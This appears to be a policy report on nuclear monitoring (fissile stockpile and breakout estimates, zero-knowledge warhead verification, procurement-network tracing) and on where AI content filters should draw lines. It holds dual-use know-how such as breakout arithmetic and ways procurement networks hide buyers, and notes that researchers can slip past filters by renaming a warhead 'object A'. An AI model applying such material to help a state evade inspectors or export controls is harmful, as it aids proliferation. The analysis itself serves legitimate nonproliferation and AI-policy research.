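Analysts use similar methods on countries that already have nuclear weapons. To estimate a plutonium stockpile, they use satellite images to help establish when a reactor was running, calculate how much plutonium it would have made, and subtract any that the state has not separated or has used up in tests. Official disclosures are better when they exist. The United States declared its government-owned plutonium in 2012, and Britain and the United States have published histories of their highly enriched uranium.

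The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of specialists, compiles estimates of the world's fissile material stocks. Its report *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the total at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium but only 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. The SIPRI yearbook lists plutonium stocks by country, with margins of error for some.

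| Country | Plutonium in or available for weapons, early 2025 | Margin as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 ± 8 tonnes | 9% |
| United States | 38.4 tonnes | None given |
| France | 6 ± 1 tonnes | 17% |
| Britain | 3.2 tonnes | None given |
| China | 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes | 21% |
| Israel | 0.87 ± 0.1 tonnes | 11% |
| India | 0.73 ± 0.17 tonnes | 23% |
| Pakistan | 0.62 ± 0.21 tonnes | 34% |
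| North Korea | 0.04 tonnes | None given |

Russia's eight-tonne margin is small as a percentage, but it equals a thousand significant quantities and exceeds the weapons plutonium of Britain and China combined. A stated margin may also leave out the uncertainty in an underlying assumption. The Israeli figure is based on the assumption that the Dimona reactor has spent part of its time since 1997 making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. If it made none, Israel could have up to 1.15 tonnes of plutonium, far outside the stated range. The North Korean figure is the 37 kilograms that the country reportedly declared in 2008, plus plutonium from later reactor runs, minus the amount used in six tests.

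Civilian stocks are easier to establish because several governments declare them each year, though few outsiders check the declarations. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts declared civilian plutonium at about 379 tonnes, of which only about 146 tonnes are under international safeguards. China last reported its civilian stock for 2016, when it was about 41 kilograms.

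A country's fissile material sets a rough upper limit on how many warheads it can have, but does not show how many it has built. Kristensen and Korda, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, estimate that number by counting missiles, submarines and aircraft, judging how many warheads each carries, and comparing the result with official statements. They do the same in more detail in the Nuclear Notebook, their series for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. For January 2026, they estimated 12,187 warheads worldwide, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles.

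They attach no margin of error to these totals and say only that the figures contain some uncertainties. The Russian total can be compared with an official estimate. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at approximately 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda thought it was probably closer to 4,400. A gap of less than 5 per cent is impressive for researchers without access to classified information, but it does not prove that either figure is right.

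China's stockpile is harder to estimate. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, but the number of silos is a poor guide to the number of warheads because China is thought to keep most of its warheads in storage, away from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has about 620 warheads, of which perhaps 34 at most were with operational forces.

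Governments are also disclosing less. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, and New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026. Public debate therefore depends more on independent estimates, and analysts have fewer official figures to check them against.

### How dangerous the arithmetic is

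A government that can run an enrichment plant employs people who know the formulas, because they need them to plan ordinary production. A group without a plant has nothing to apply them to. Iran's semi-official study shows that people close to a government under suspicion could do the calculations, or deliberately get them wrong, without a chatbot.

The US government has also treated breakout estimates as publishable. Secretary of State John Kerry gave the Senate an estimate of about two months during the negotiations, and the Congressional Research Service describes breakout time as an unclassified stand-in for Iran's capabilities. The government did protect some of the evidence behind the inputs. The Arms Control Association cites a *New York Times* report that the United States ran its own Iranian-type centrifuges to test its assumptions about their output.

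The arithmetic could still help someone plan. A government weighing whether to seek a bomb could compare uranium with plutonium, or see how a larger stock would shorten the warning that other countries get. Heinonen's fact sheet compares breakout times with the time inspectors would need to notice, about two weeks if Iran hid nothing and about three months if it did. He wrote it to show negotiators how long they would have to react, but a weapons planner could use it too. A model could run hundreds of such comparisons in an afternoon. That would help, though probably only a little, because a state able to act on the results could do the work itself in a few weeks.

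Honest users may want the same help simply because even good sources contain errors. The Arms Control Association's 2020 paper gives four kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, half the IAEA's figure. The Congressional Research Service gives Iran's 440.9 kilograms as the weight of the gas, although the IAEA was counting only the uranium in it. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the gas by weight, so a reader who took the wording literally would understate the stock by about a third. IPFM's update lists 116.1 tonnes of Russian plutonium as unavailable for weapons, but the parts it lists add up to 106.1, which matches the SIPRI table. A model willing to discuss the subject could catch all three errors in seconds.

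### Where a filter could draw the line

When an analyst and a weapons official type the same breakout question, a filter that uses only the text has to refuse both or answer both. On such questions its Youden's J, a measure of how well it separates the two groups, is zero however well the developer trains it.

The rest of the conversation may help distinguish an analyst from a weapons official. An analyst may paste in an inspection report and ask how uncertain the breakout estimate is, while an official may go on to ask how to make the plant faster. But the official can also paste in the same report or stop after the breakout question. A filter can separate the two only when their questions differ, which is clearest when someone asks how to build something.

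That suggests a line between inventory arithmetic and plant design. Arithmetic takes a plant's capacity as given and works out amounts and times. Design concerns how to reach that capacity or increase it. Albright and Stricker observed something close to this line in their reply to the Iranian study. They printed every step of the calculation, but when they came to how a plant would change over to weapon-grade production, they called the subject "sensitive" and declined to discuss it in detail. A developer could adopt a similar rule:

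| Request | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| Convert a published stock into significant quantities | Answer |
| Estimate breakout time from a stated stock and capacity | Answer, with the assumptions and a range |
| Explain why two published estimates differ | Answer |
| Estimate the capacity of a plant from public evidence | Give published ranges, without deriving them from the machines' design |
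| Say how long changing a plant over would take | Give published ranges, without the method |
| Design, arrange or improve enrichment equipment | Refuse |

Such a rule is narrower than a ban on enrichment as a topic and would allow nearly all the calculations above, but analysts would lose some precision. Someone repeating Heinonen's calculation would have to use the whole published range for the machines' output and might report, for example, seven to eleven months instead of seven to eight. The wider range would have better reflected how little the public knew about the true output.

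AI restrictions hinder analysts more where published estimates are imprecise. SIPRI lists the capacity of North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon as 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year and believes that the country runs at least one more plant. To narrow that range, an analyst has to reason about what kind of centrifuges the plant holds and how well they work, which is a legitimate purpose but comes close to plant design.

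Requests to find the combination of stockpile and timing that would give inspectors the least warning are just as difficult. They involve only arithmetic, not plant design, and the answer would help a government planning to break out. An inspection planner needs the same answer to decide how often to visit. A rule based on content can't handle either case well, and a developer who wants to help the inspector would need to know who is asking.

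## Verifying warheads without revealing their design

Outside researchers can estimate how many warheads a country has, but a treaty to dismantle them would require inspectors to confirm that a particular object in a container is a warhead. Past treaties avoided the problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) puts the last declared total under New START at 2,893 deployed warheads for the United States and Russia together. The treaty did not count warheads in storage, retired warheads or short-range weapons.

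A government could hand over a fake and hide the real warhead. Inspectors could rule this out by opening the container, but they would then learn how the weapon is built. Governments fear that rivals would use such knowledge against them. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) adds that many people read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as forbidding the disclosure. A workable method therefore has to accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal nothing else. After accepting an object, inspectors still have to follow it through the dismantling plant to make sure nobody swaps it or diverts its fissile material.

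### Attributes, templates and information barriers

The simplest approach is for the two sides to agree on properties, called attributes, that a warhead should have, and test the object for each one. Russia, the United States and the IAEA took this approach in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. According to *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012), the initiative's checks covered only the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and limits on the mix of isotopes, the different forms of the element. A host who knows the thresholds also knows which fakes would pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) points out that the list itself may be sensitive because it has to describe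 real warheads.

Inspectors can instead compare each object with a reference warhead, or template. This stricter test can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that material is missing, but it works only if the reference is real. Inspectors might arrive unannounced at a missile base, choose a missile at random and take the reference from it, on the assumption that a country would not arm its missiles with dummies. They would then have to guard the reference for as long as it was needed under the treaty. Vavrek and his co-authors leave this problem open, because solving it requires secret information about how a country handles its warheads.

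With either approach, the instruments pick up secret data. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the equipment doesn't leak secret data, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't rigged the result. Modern chips make this very hard because they contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, which have larger parts, but someone would still have to check the software.

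### A proof with marbles and neutrons

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston wanted to verify warheads without recording secret design information at all. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their 2012 paper explains the idea with a marble game, and a slightly different game fits the version they published in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

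Suppose a host has two closed bags of 300 marbles each and wants to prove to an inspector that both hold the same number without revealing that number. The two agree beforehand on a total of 1,000 marbles.

1. Out of the inspector's sight, the host puts 700 marbles into each of two covered buckets.
2. The inspector decides at random which bucket goes with which bag.
3. The host empties each bag into its bucket.
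4. The inspector uncovers the buckets and counts 1,000 marbles in each. He knew that number already, so he learns only that the bags match.

If the second bag holds 250 marbles, its bucket ends up with 950 and the inspector notices. The host could try to hide the shortfall by putting 750 marbles into one bucket beforehand, but he can't control which bag the inspector assigns to it. Half the time, the totals will be 1,050 and 950. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. If a count always exposes a mismatch, the exact figure for five rounds is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 per cent.

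In the real method, the bags are the reference warhead and the object under inspection, and the marbles are neutrons that pass through them. The buckets are detectors, tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. The bubbles remain, so the host can expose the detectors in advance. For each detector,

final count = (N_max − N_ref) + N_item

where N_max is the agreed total, N_ref is the count that the reference would produce and N_item is the count from the inspected object. If the two objects match, every detector shows N_max, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

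Random variation in the final count does not reveal the secret either. Larger counts vary more, but the variation depends only on the total, so it is the same whatever the container holds. This protection applies only if the host is honest and careful. A fake leaves an image of its differences from the reference, which may reveal something about both. That risk might deter cheating, but a host who prepared a detector badly by mistake would also face it.

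Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method at Princeton with seven detectors and a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. They tested one matching pattern and four altered ones, ten times each, with an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. The counts for the matching pattern varied around that total by about as much as chance predicts. Three of the altered patterns gave clearly different counts. The result was less clear for the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A matching pattern would produce a deviation that large about once in 77 tests, so inspectors would want to repeat the measurement.

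Philippe and his co-authors also worked out how well a cheat could do if everything except the reference were fake. With n objects in total, his chance of escaping one round is at most

1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

where β is the chance that a mismatched object and detector pass the test. For ten objects and a β of 10 per cent, the result is 19 per cent. A second independent round reduces it to less than 4 per cent.

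The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Vavrek and his co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) object that such neutrons alone cannot distinguish weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. The Princeton group has proposed measuring at several energies to address this.

### The resonance method from MIT

The MIT method uses the fact that each isotope absorbs radiation at characteristic energies, called resonances. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the object and then strikes a foil that contains some of the same isotopes, in amounts only the host knows. Detectors record the radiation the foil gives off. Because the foil stays the same for the reference and the inspected object, a difference in the signal means that the two objects differ. But an inspector who doesn't know what is in the foil cannot easily work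 out how much of each isotope the object contains.

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested this with depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, as the stand-in for a warhead and lead as the fake. They measured the discrepancy between two objects as

ν = (T_candidate − T_template) / √(δ_candidate² + δ_template²)

where T is the strength of the uranium signal and δ its uncertainty. A ν of 3 means that the difference is three times what chance would typically produce.

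A later MIT experiment, by Kowitt and colleagues with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, used neutrons instead of photons. It built on *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) and added an information barrier with no digital parts. The barrier has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The components are large enough to X-ray or take apart. The inspector sees two counts, one from neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one from neutrons that it doesn't, and divides the first by the second.

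| Experiment | Stand-in for the warhead | Object compared with it | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vavrek and colleagues | Depleted uranium | The same object, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| Vavrek and colleagues | Depleted uranium | Lead only | 7.9 to 10.7 |
| Vavrek and colleagues | Depleted uranium | Half uranium, half lead | 4.6 |
| Kowitt and colleagues | Highly enriched uranium | Depleted uranium | About 6 |

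The choice of alarm threshold matters even with numbers this large. At a threshold of 3, chance alone would produce about three false alarms among 1,000 genuine warheads, and each could cause a diplomatic crisis. A threshold of 5 would almost eliminate false alarms, but the object that was half lead would have passed. Longer measurements would make the choice easier, except where the equipment drifts. In the 2017 paper, day-to-day changes in the beam caused most of the 1.7 discrepancy between identical objects. In the later experiment, the neutron source's output varied by more than 15 per cent on one day, and the main result uses only the two days when it was stable.

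The photon experiment took about an hour per object, but a real warhead would block much more of the beam. Vavrek and his co-authors estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could still measure a warhead in 15 minutes to about five hours per angle.

The MIT photon method isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because inspectors see the detailed signal and not just a match or mismatch. Using a simplified mathematical model that left out the secret foil, Fichtlscherer and colleagues found that many such measurements could together reveal an object's internal structure. Kowitt's barrier discards most of the signal before anyone can record it, which should reduce this risk. However, he and his co-authors have not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right materials in the wrong arrangement, or worked out how the two sides would check the detector, power supply and cables.

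### How states without nuclear weapons take part

On rare occasions, governments have let outsiders near a real weapon. In the Black Sea experiment of 1989, the Soviet Union invited independent American scientists to measure the radiation from one. The Trilateral Initiative went further by including the IAEA, most of whose member states have no nuclear weapons. An attribute test suited the agency because its inspectors could confirm that plutonium was present without handling a secret reference object.

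Britain and Norway began working together on warhead verification in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they reversed roles, with Norway playing the state with nuclear weapons and Britain supplying the inspectors. The mock warhead contained a common industrial radioactive source instead of fissile material. The two countries also developed an information barrier together, which gave Norwegian scientists practical experience with equipment they might one day have to trust. Goldston likewise argues in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, an American Physical Society article, that the inspection system will be easier to check if everyone has developed it together.

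The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification brought many more countries into this work. According to its *Phase I Summary Report*, the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, set it up with more than 25 states with and without nuclear weapons. It first met in March 2015. Its members started with written procedures and moved on to exercises. Germany and France led one called NuDiVe, in which inspectors had to confirm that nobody diverted material during a simulated dismantlement. Belgium led a demonstration of detection technology. The *EU Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, from the European Union's diplomatic service, cites such exercises as evidence that countries can cooperate without exposing sensitive information.

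That evidence is good for procedures, such as how to seal a room or search a departing vehicle. It is weaker for measurements because a mock warhead contains no real secret, so its owner has little to lose if the equipment leaks information.

### After New START

*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Washington wanted a new agreement and had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits informally. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. It also reports funding cuts at the State Department, which helped found the international partnership.

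No state has ever tried to confirm the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. The end of the treaty removed the most likely framework for starting such inspections, but research has continued. Kowitt and his co-authors cite a recent study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines a zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. The study is encouraging because China has never agreed to limit its long-range nuclear weapons.

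The United Nations has also established a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on verification. The resolution, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), put the subject on the agenda of the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. In April, specialists met in Cape Town to discuss how to build up expertise in states without nuclear weapons (Open Nuclear Network, *Andreas Persbo Speaks at Cape Town Workshop on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*). In May, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation launched a report on how to negotiate verification (VCDNP, *Report Launch*, 2026). Methods that take a decade to develop must be ready before negotiators ask for them, so a period without treaties is a sensible time to work on them.

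### Why the research comes close to weapons physics

A verification researcher has to know what signal a warhead produces in a detector. That requires a reference object, real or simulated, and a way to calculate how radiation travels through it. These calculations follow many individual particles as they scatter or disappear. The Princeton group used a program from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. The researcher also has to look for ways to cheat the test, because a test that nobody has tried to fool provides little assurance.

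Academics have dealt with this by keeping the objects simple. Aluminium cubes can show that a procedure hides a pattern, and lead and uranium plates can show that a detector distinguishes materials. When researchers need something closer to a warhead, they use deliberately simplified theoretical models, including some that scientists from the Black Sea experiment published in 1990. Using simple objects and models lets anyone check the work. Vavrek and his colleagues put their data and analysis code online, and Kowitt's group put its circuit design online.

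The NNSA, which advised Anthropic on which nuclear conversations to flag, helped to fund both the Princeton demonstration and MIT's photon experiment. The papers from this open research repeatedly discuss warheads, plutonium and ways to deceive inspectors. NNSA staff would presumably recognise such work as legitimate, but the classifier they helped to build might still flag conversations about it.

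### Which tasks suit a general AI model

Protocol proofs carry no design risk, because they work the same way for marbles and warheads. They also benefit from a second reader. To guard against tampering, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply n copies of the equipment. The host would take apart all but two of them, and the parties would use those two interchangeably. The paper gives the chance of undetected tampering as

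p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

which is one in 45 for ten copies. But that is the chance that two particular copies both survive. If one altered copy were enough to leak the secret, it would survive with a probability of 2/n, or one in five. A model that can check mathematical proofs could easily find a gap like this.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which describes a protocol for tracking warheads, is another example. The protocol lets a country prove that its records comply with a treaty without revealing where the warheads are, and it doesn't involve how they work. The statistics of false alarms and most detector simulation are equally harmless. The Princeton group had to correct its bubble counts because some bubbles hid others in photographs, a problem that any programmer could discuss with a chatbot.

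The risk grows as the simulated object becomes more realistic, because the program's input gradually becomes a description of a weapon. A developer could let an AI model help with the detector, the radiation source and the analysis, but not with adding realistic detail to the object. Running a calculation on a published, simplified warhead model reveals little that is new, but asking the AI to correct the simplifications would be a request for design information.

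Requests about cheating need a similar distinction. A model can safely explain that a fake warhead might have the wrong material or arrangement. Working out the best fake for a particular warhead and test is more sensitive, although it would mainly help a state that already has warheads to evade a treaty. Reconstructing a hidden object from inspection data is more worrying because it could give a warhead design to a country that has none. That danger is mostly theoretical for now, since no treaty inspections have produced such data.

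Some work belongs in cleared facilities whatever an AI developer decides, including measurements on real warheads, simulations of their designs and the final judgement on whether a method leaks anything important. Much of this information is Restricted Data under US law, and other nuclear powers protect their own designs. Vavrek and his co-authors accept that weapons laboratories must assess any method before governments adopt it. Specialists at those laboratories could use an AI model on a classified network, as Los Alamos already does for other research.

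The researchers most likely to encounter refusals are therefore academics and specialists in states without nuclear weapons, who do the open part of the work. They can often avoid a filter by writing about "object A" instead of a warhead, which works just as well for a proof or a statistical test. Changing the wording doesn't help when they need a summary of a Chinese paper on warhead verification or a comparison of ten years of exercise reports, because the documents themselves contain the nuclear terms. The Princeton and early MIT experiments succeeded without today's AI models, so refusals would slow this research but not stop it.

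## Tracing illicit procurement networks

Tracing a covert purchasing network requires much less knowledge of physics than verifying a warhead. A nuclear weapons programme needs machine tools, valves, bearings and measuring instruments, many of which ordinary factories also use. Governments restrict exports of the more capable versions, so the programme buys through front companies, which hide the real customer, and brokers, who arrange the deals. These intermediaries still have to deal with manufacturers, shipping lines and banks, which leaves records that outsiders can buy or look up. Investigators work backwards from those records to the customer.

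### Records and the people who use them

Records of individual shipments are often the most useful, because they name the sender and the recipient. Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2021) point out in *Signals in the Noise* that national trade statistics show only what one country sold to another.

| Record | What an investigator can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping and customs records | Who sent what to whom | Misspelt names, vague descriptions of goods |
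| Company registries | Owners, directors, addresses | The registered owner may be a stand-in |
| Tender notices | What a state body wants and who supplies it | Secret programmes rarely advertise |
| Court files | Orders, messages and payments | They usually appear years after the deal |
| Sanctions and export-control lists | Names that governments already suspect | Incomplete |

Records from one country can fill gaps in another's. Chinese trade data are expensive and often leave out the foreign buyer, according to the technology and security site OODA Loop, but the buyer's country may have recorded the same shipment as an import.

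Non-profit groups and research centres publish much of the open work, including C4ADS in Washington, Project Alpha at King's College London and the Institute for Science and International Security, whose case studies cover a China-based network that supplied Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Journalists also investigate these networks. Iran International's *Iran runs covert nuclear procurement network with Vienna-based front firms* (2025) linked companies in Austria to an Iranian Defence Ministry body that the US government regards as the successor to Iran's earlier weapons programme.

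Customs services enforce the controls at the border, and banks see the payments. *Trade finance's new front line*, published by Trade Treasury Payments, explains that sensitive goods are harder for a bank to spot than sanctioned people because the bank has to judge what the goods are, whether they are described honestly, where they are going and who is involved. Banks often do this with keyword filters and fixed lists.

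### How investigators mapped Pakistan's suppliers

In 2019 C4ADS used public trade records to look for unknown companies buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme. It started with 55 of the organisations that the US Commerce Department and Japan's trade ministry had listed as buyers for the programme. It searched shipping records for every foreign company that had sold to them, then looked for those suppliers' other Pakistani customers. The search covered about 36,000 shipments and produced 3,080 new names.

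Sharing a supplier with a weapons programme proves little, since a bearing maker may have hundreds of customers. Analysts can rank companies by how many of the suspect suppliers they use and how much of their trade goes through them, then check registries, property records and satellite images. In *Trick of the Trade*, its report on the project, C4ADS (2020) judged 46 entities to be at high risk of buying illicitly for the programme, about one for every 67 names on the long list.

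Investigators also build on each other's work. C4ADS (2020) used trade records to map connections between the Pakistani company Kepler Corporation and companies that the United States or Japan had listed. C4ADS also mentions Galaxy Corporation, which Project Alpha had identified four years earlier as a probable front for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission.

While the research was under way, the Commerce Department added at least six of the 46 companies that C4ADS considered most suspicious to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. This is good evidence for the method, but the department has its own intelligence and may have found the six without help, and most of the 46 were still only suspects.

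The manual search took a lot of work, so C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative tried to automate parts of it. They trained one model to recognise listed companies by their addresses, goods and trading partners, even when their names were garbled. It found up to twice as many of those companies' shipments as a simple name search. In one weekly batch it flagged 46 of 6,179 shipments, and analysts needed about an hour to check them and rejected only two. However, the model was poor at finding companies that weren't already on a list.

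For that, the team used an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary shipment records. A badly reconstructed record indicates an unusual shipment that an analyst should check. The model produced 50 leads from 4.3 million records, and the Commerce Department listed at least four of those companies during the project. Another lead was a company about half an hour from an enrichment plant, with no trace online or in company registries. It had received lathes, heat exchangers and valves. The manual search had missed it because it had no recorded trade with any known suspect. The department later acted against two of the company's foreign suppliers.

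C4ADS did all this with specialised models. A chatbot is more useful for the reading that follows, such as summarising a court file, translating a registry entry or explaining what a listed part is normally used for.

### North Korea after the UN Panel of Experts

A UN Panel of Experts reported twice a year on how countries were applying sanctions against North Korea until its mandate expired on 30 April 2024, after Russia vetoed an extension. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), eleven countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024. Neither Russia nor China belongs to it, and some members of the Security Council seem to think it lacks the authority of a UN body.

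The team has published three reports. The first covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, and the second covered its cyber operations. The third, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out in September and relies on information from member governments and open sources. For the second report, the team also used intelligence from private companies, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). Before publishing the third, the team told 35 countries what it was about to publish and gave them a chance to respond. This is a useful check because the team's members mostly agree with each other.

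These findings inform sanctions policy. In October 2026 the eleven countries and the European Union cited them in a statement welcoming new sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). But none of the three reports is mainly about how North Korea equips its nuclear programme. In June 2026 the country unveiled a facility that South Korea assessed to be another enrichment plant. With no UN panel to trace where its equipment came from, more of that work falls to independent investigators.

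### Language models on names and goods

Researchers have tested language models on three parts of this work. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if two records describe the same person, company or ship, using records from sanctions lists, company registries and similar sources in 45 jurisdictions. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tests three open-weight models on deciding which of 12,200 invented bank customers might be people on the British and EU sanctions lists. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' judgments with a university compliance officer's on whether 50 British research projects should be subject to export controls.

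| Study | Result for comparison | Result with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Older matching program: F1 of 91.3% | GPT-4o: F1 of 99.0%; a small DeepSeek model run locally: 98.2% |
| Huyut | Simple date-of-birth rule: no listed people missed, 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 sent for further checks | 1.6 to 2.2% of listed people missed, 0.6 to 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 sent for further checks |
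| Alotaibi and colleagues | GPT-4o with a plain question: 73.5% accuracy | GPT-4o with an expert's checklist: 86% accuracy |

F1 combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of claimed matches that are correct, and R is the share of real matches that the system finds. The older program found over 99 per cent of the real matches, but nearly one in six of its claimed matches was wrong. For example, it matched two men on a Pakistani list with near certainty because they had the same name, although their identity numbers and fathers' names differed. An investigator who made that mistake would accuse the wrong man. Every system's scores are inflated, however, because most of the pairs were real matches, and a program that answered yes every time would score 87 per cent. Smith and colleagues also left deliberate evasion out of the test.

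Huyut's models cleared many innocent customers without an investigation, but they also cleared some listed people. The simple rule missed no listed people once Huyut excluded 21 invented customers with faulty birth dates. Before that correction, the models had seemed about as safe as the rule. He recommends a fixed date check before any model processes a case, and he recommends that a person review every doubt about a name.

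In the export-control study, GPT-4o missed one in eight of the projects that needed controls, even with the checklist. Giving it the full British control list made almost no difference. When the researchers added a Saudi university to a project's partners, both models changed their answer from "not controlled" to "controlled", but adding a Dutch university changed nothing. A model that responds this way could lead an investigator to focus on foreign names instead of suspicious trade.

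SIPRI (2025) reports that national export authorities are also exploring AI to help classify goods, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has a tool that suggests possible categories for an expert to review. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reports the results of trying Claude Opus 4.8 on a few examples. The model combined different parts of the American rules correctly but sometimes relied on hints in the question. The institute did not measure an accuracy rate. It argues that a model has to be at least as reliable as a licensing officer to save any work, because checking a classification takes as long as making one.

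Neither IAPS nor Alotaibi and colleagues mention any refusals. In Huyut's pilot, the three models he kept gave usable answers to 96 to 100 per cent of alerts. He dropped a fourth, with only 59 per cent, because it used up its space on hidden reasoning before reaching a decision. These results are mildly encouraging for investigators, but none of the tests focused on nuclear purchasing, so they can't show how often a nuclear classifier would interrupt investigations of it.

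### Explaining a past deal and planning a new one

Anthropic forbids customers to acquire weapons illegally or to "circumvent regulatory controls (including licensing or export controls) for their acquisition or transfer". The April 2026 wording in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) covered weapons "or their precursors". Buying a heat exchanger for a bomb programme would presumably fall under Anthropic's general ban on helping to produce nuclear weapons, even though a heat exchanger is not a weapon and not obviously a precursor. OpenAI prohibits weapons procurement, and Google relies on its ban on illegal activity.

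None of these clauses forbids explaining how a network operated. But an account of how a broker got past the controls gives investigators evidence and also shows other brokers how to do the same. A developer might try to separate these two uses by asking whether the user wants to understand a past transaction or arrange a new one.

| About a past transaction | About a future transaction |
|---|---|
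| How did this convicted broker hide the real customer? | How can I hide the real customer for this order? |
| Why did customs officers stop this shipment? | What should I change so that they don't stop mine? |
| Which other companies have the same directors as this front company? | How can I keep anyone from connecting my companies? |
| What did this licence application leave out? | What can I leave out of my application? |

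The rule works well on these pairs because each request on the right is for help concealing a purchase, but it works less well on other requests. An honest exporter who asks whether next month's shipment needs a licence is planning a future transaction, and a model should help him comply. A customs officer may need to know which route a network is likely to try next. But a buyer for a weapons programme can put all his questions in the past tense and apply the answers himself.

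Researchers sometimes also have to devise new evasion methods. Huyut's fictitious customers included listed people under altered spellings, because a screening system needs to be tested on disguised names. Arterburn and colleagues planned to study how countermeasures might weaken their own methods. A filter that refused all requests about future evasion would block both projects.

A better rule would base refusals on whether the answer would make a particular purchase harder to detect. The model could then explain documented cases, help exporters comply and discuss in general terms how networks adapt, but refuse to rewrite a shipping description or design an ownership structure to hide the buyer. The date of the transaction would be one of several clues. Test data would remain difficult, since a fake company realistic enough to test a bank's screening might also get past it. A model could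 reduce this risk by supplying obviously fictional records that work in a closed test system but could not be used to open an account.

### How much an answer gives away

Most of this work needs little sensitive technical knowledge. An investigator has to know that exports of a certain type of valve are restricted, but doesn't need to know how to build the machine it goes into. The control lists are public. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit directs exporters to the guidelines and item lists published by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. Shipping records are usually even less technical. The records for the company near the enrichment plant didn't describe the goods well enough to show whether any needed a licence.

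Many of the warning signs are also public, because companies need to know them to watch for them. CNS's *Artificial Intelligence (Machine Learning)* is part of a set of online guidance with chapters on acquisition methods, case studies and red flags. A model that repeats this material gives a buyer little that he couldn't find himself in an afternoon.

The model could help a dishonest buyer more by applying the material to his own paperwork. He could upload a draft order and ask what a bank would find suspicious. An exporter who wants to avoid supplying a front company might ask the same about an order he has received. Here the model could point out the problems and recommend contacting the licensing authority, without suggesting how to remove them. Even the list of problems would help a dishonest buyer a little, so requests like these are probably the strongest case for caution.

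The damage also depends on how easily the buyer can change what gives him away. He can quickly replace a company name or a description of goods, but it is much harder to stop needing specialised equipment that only a few manufacturers make, so the supplier search can still work after it is published. Investigators lose more if a buyer learns which companies they are watching or exactly what triggers a bank's alarm, but a public model normally has no access to that information unless someone uploads it. Arterburn and colleagues also warn that some governments may respond to published investigations by restricting access to their trade records.

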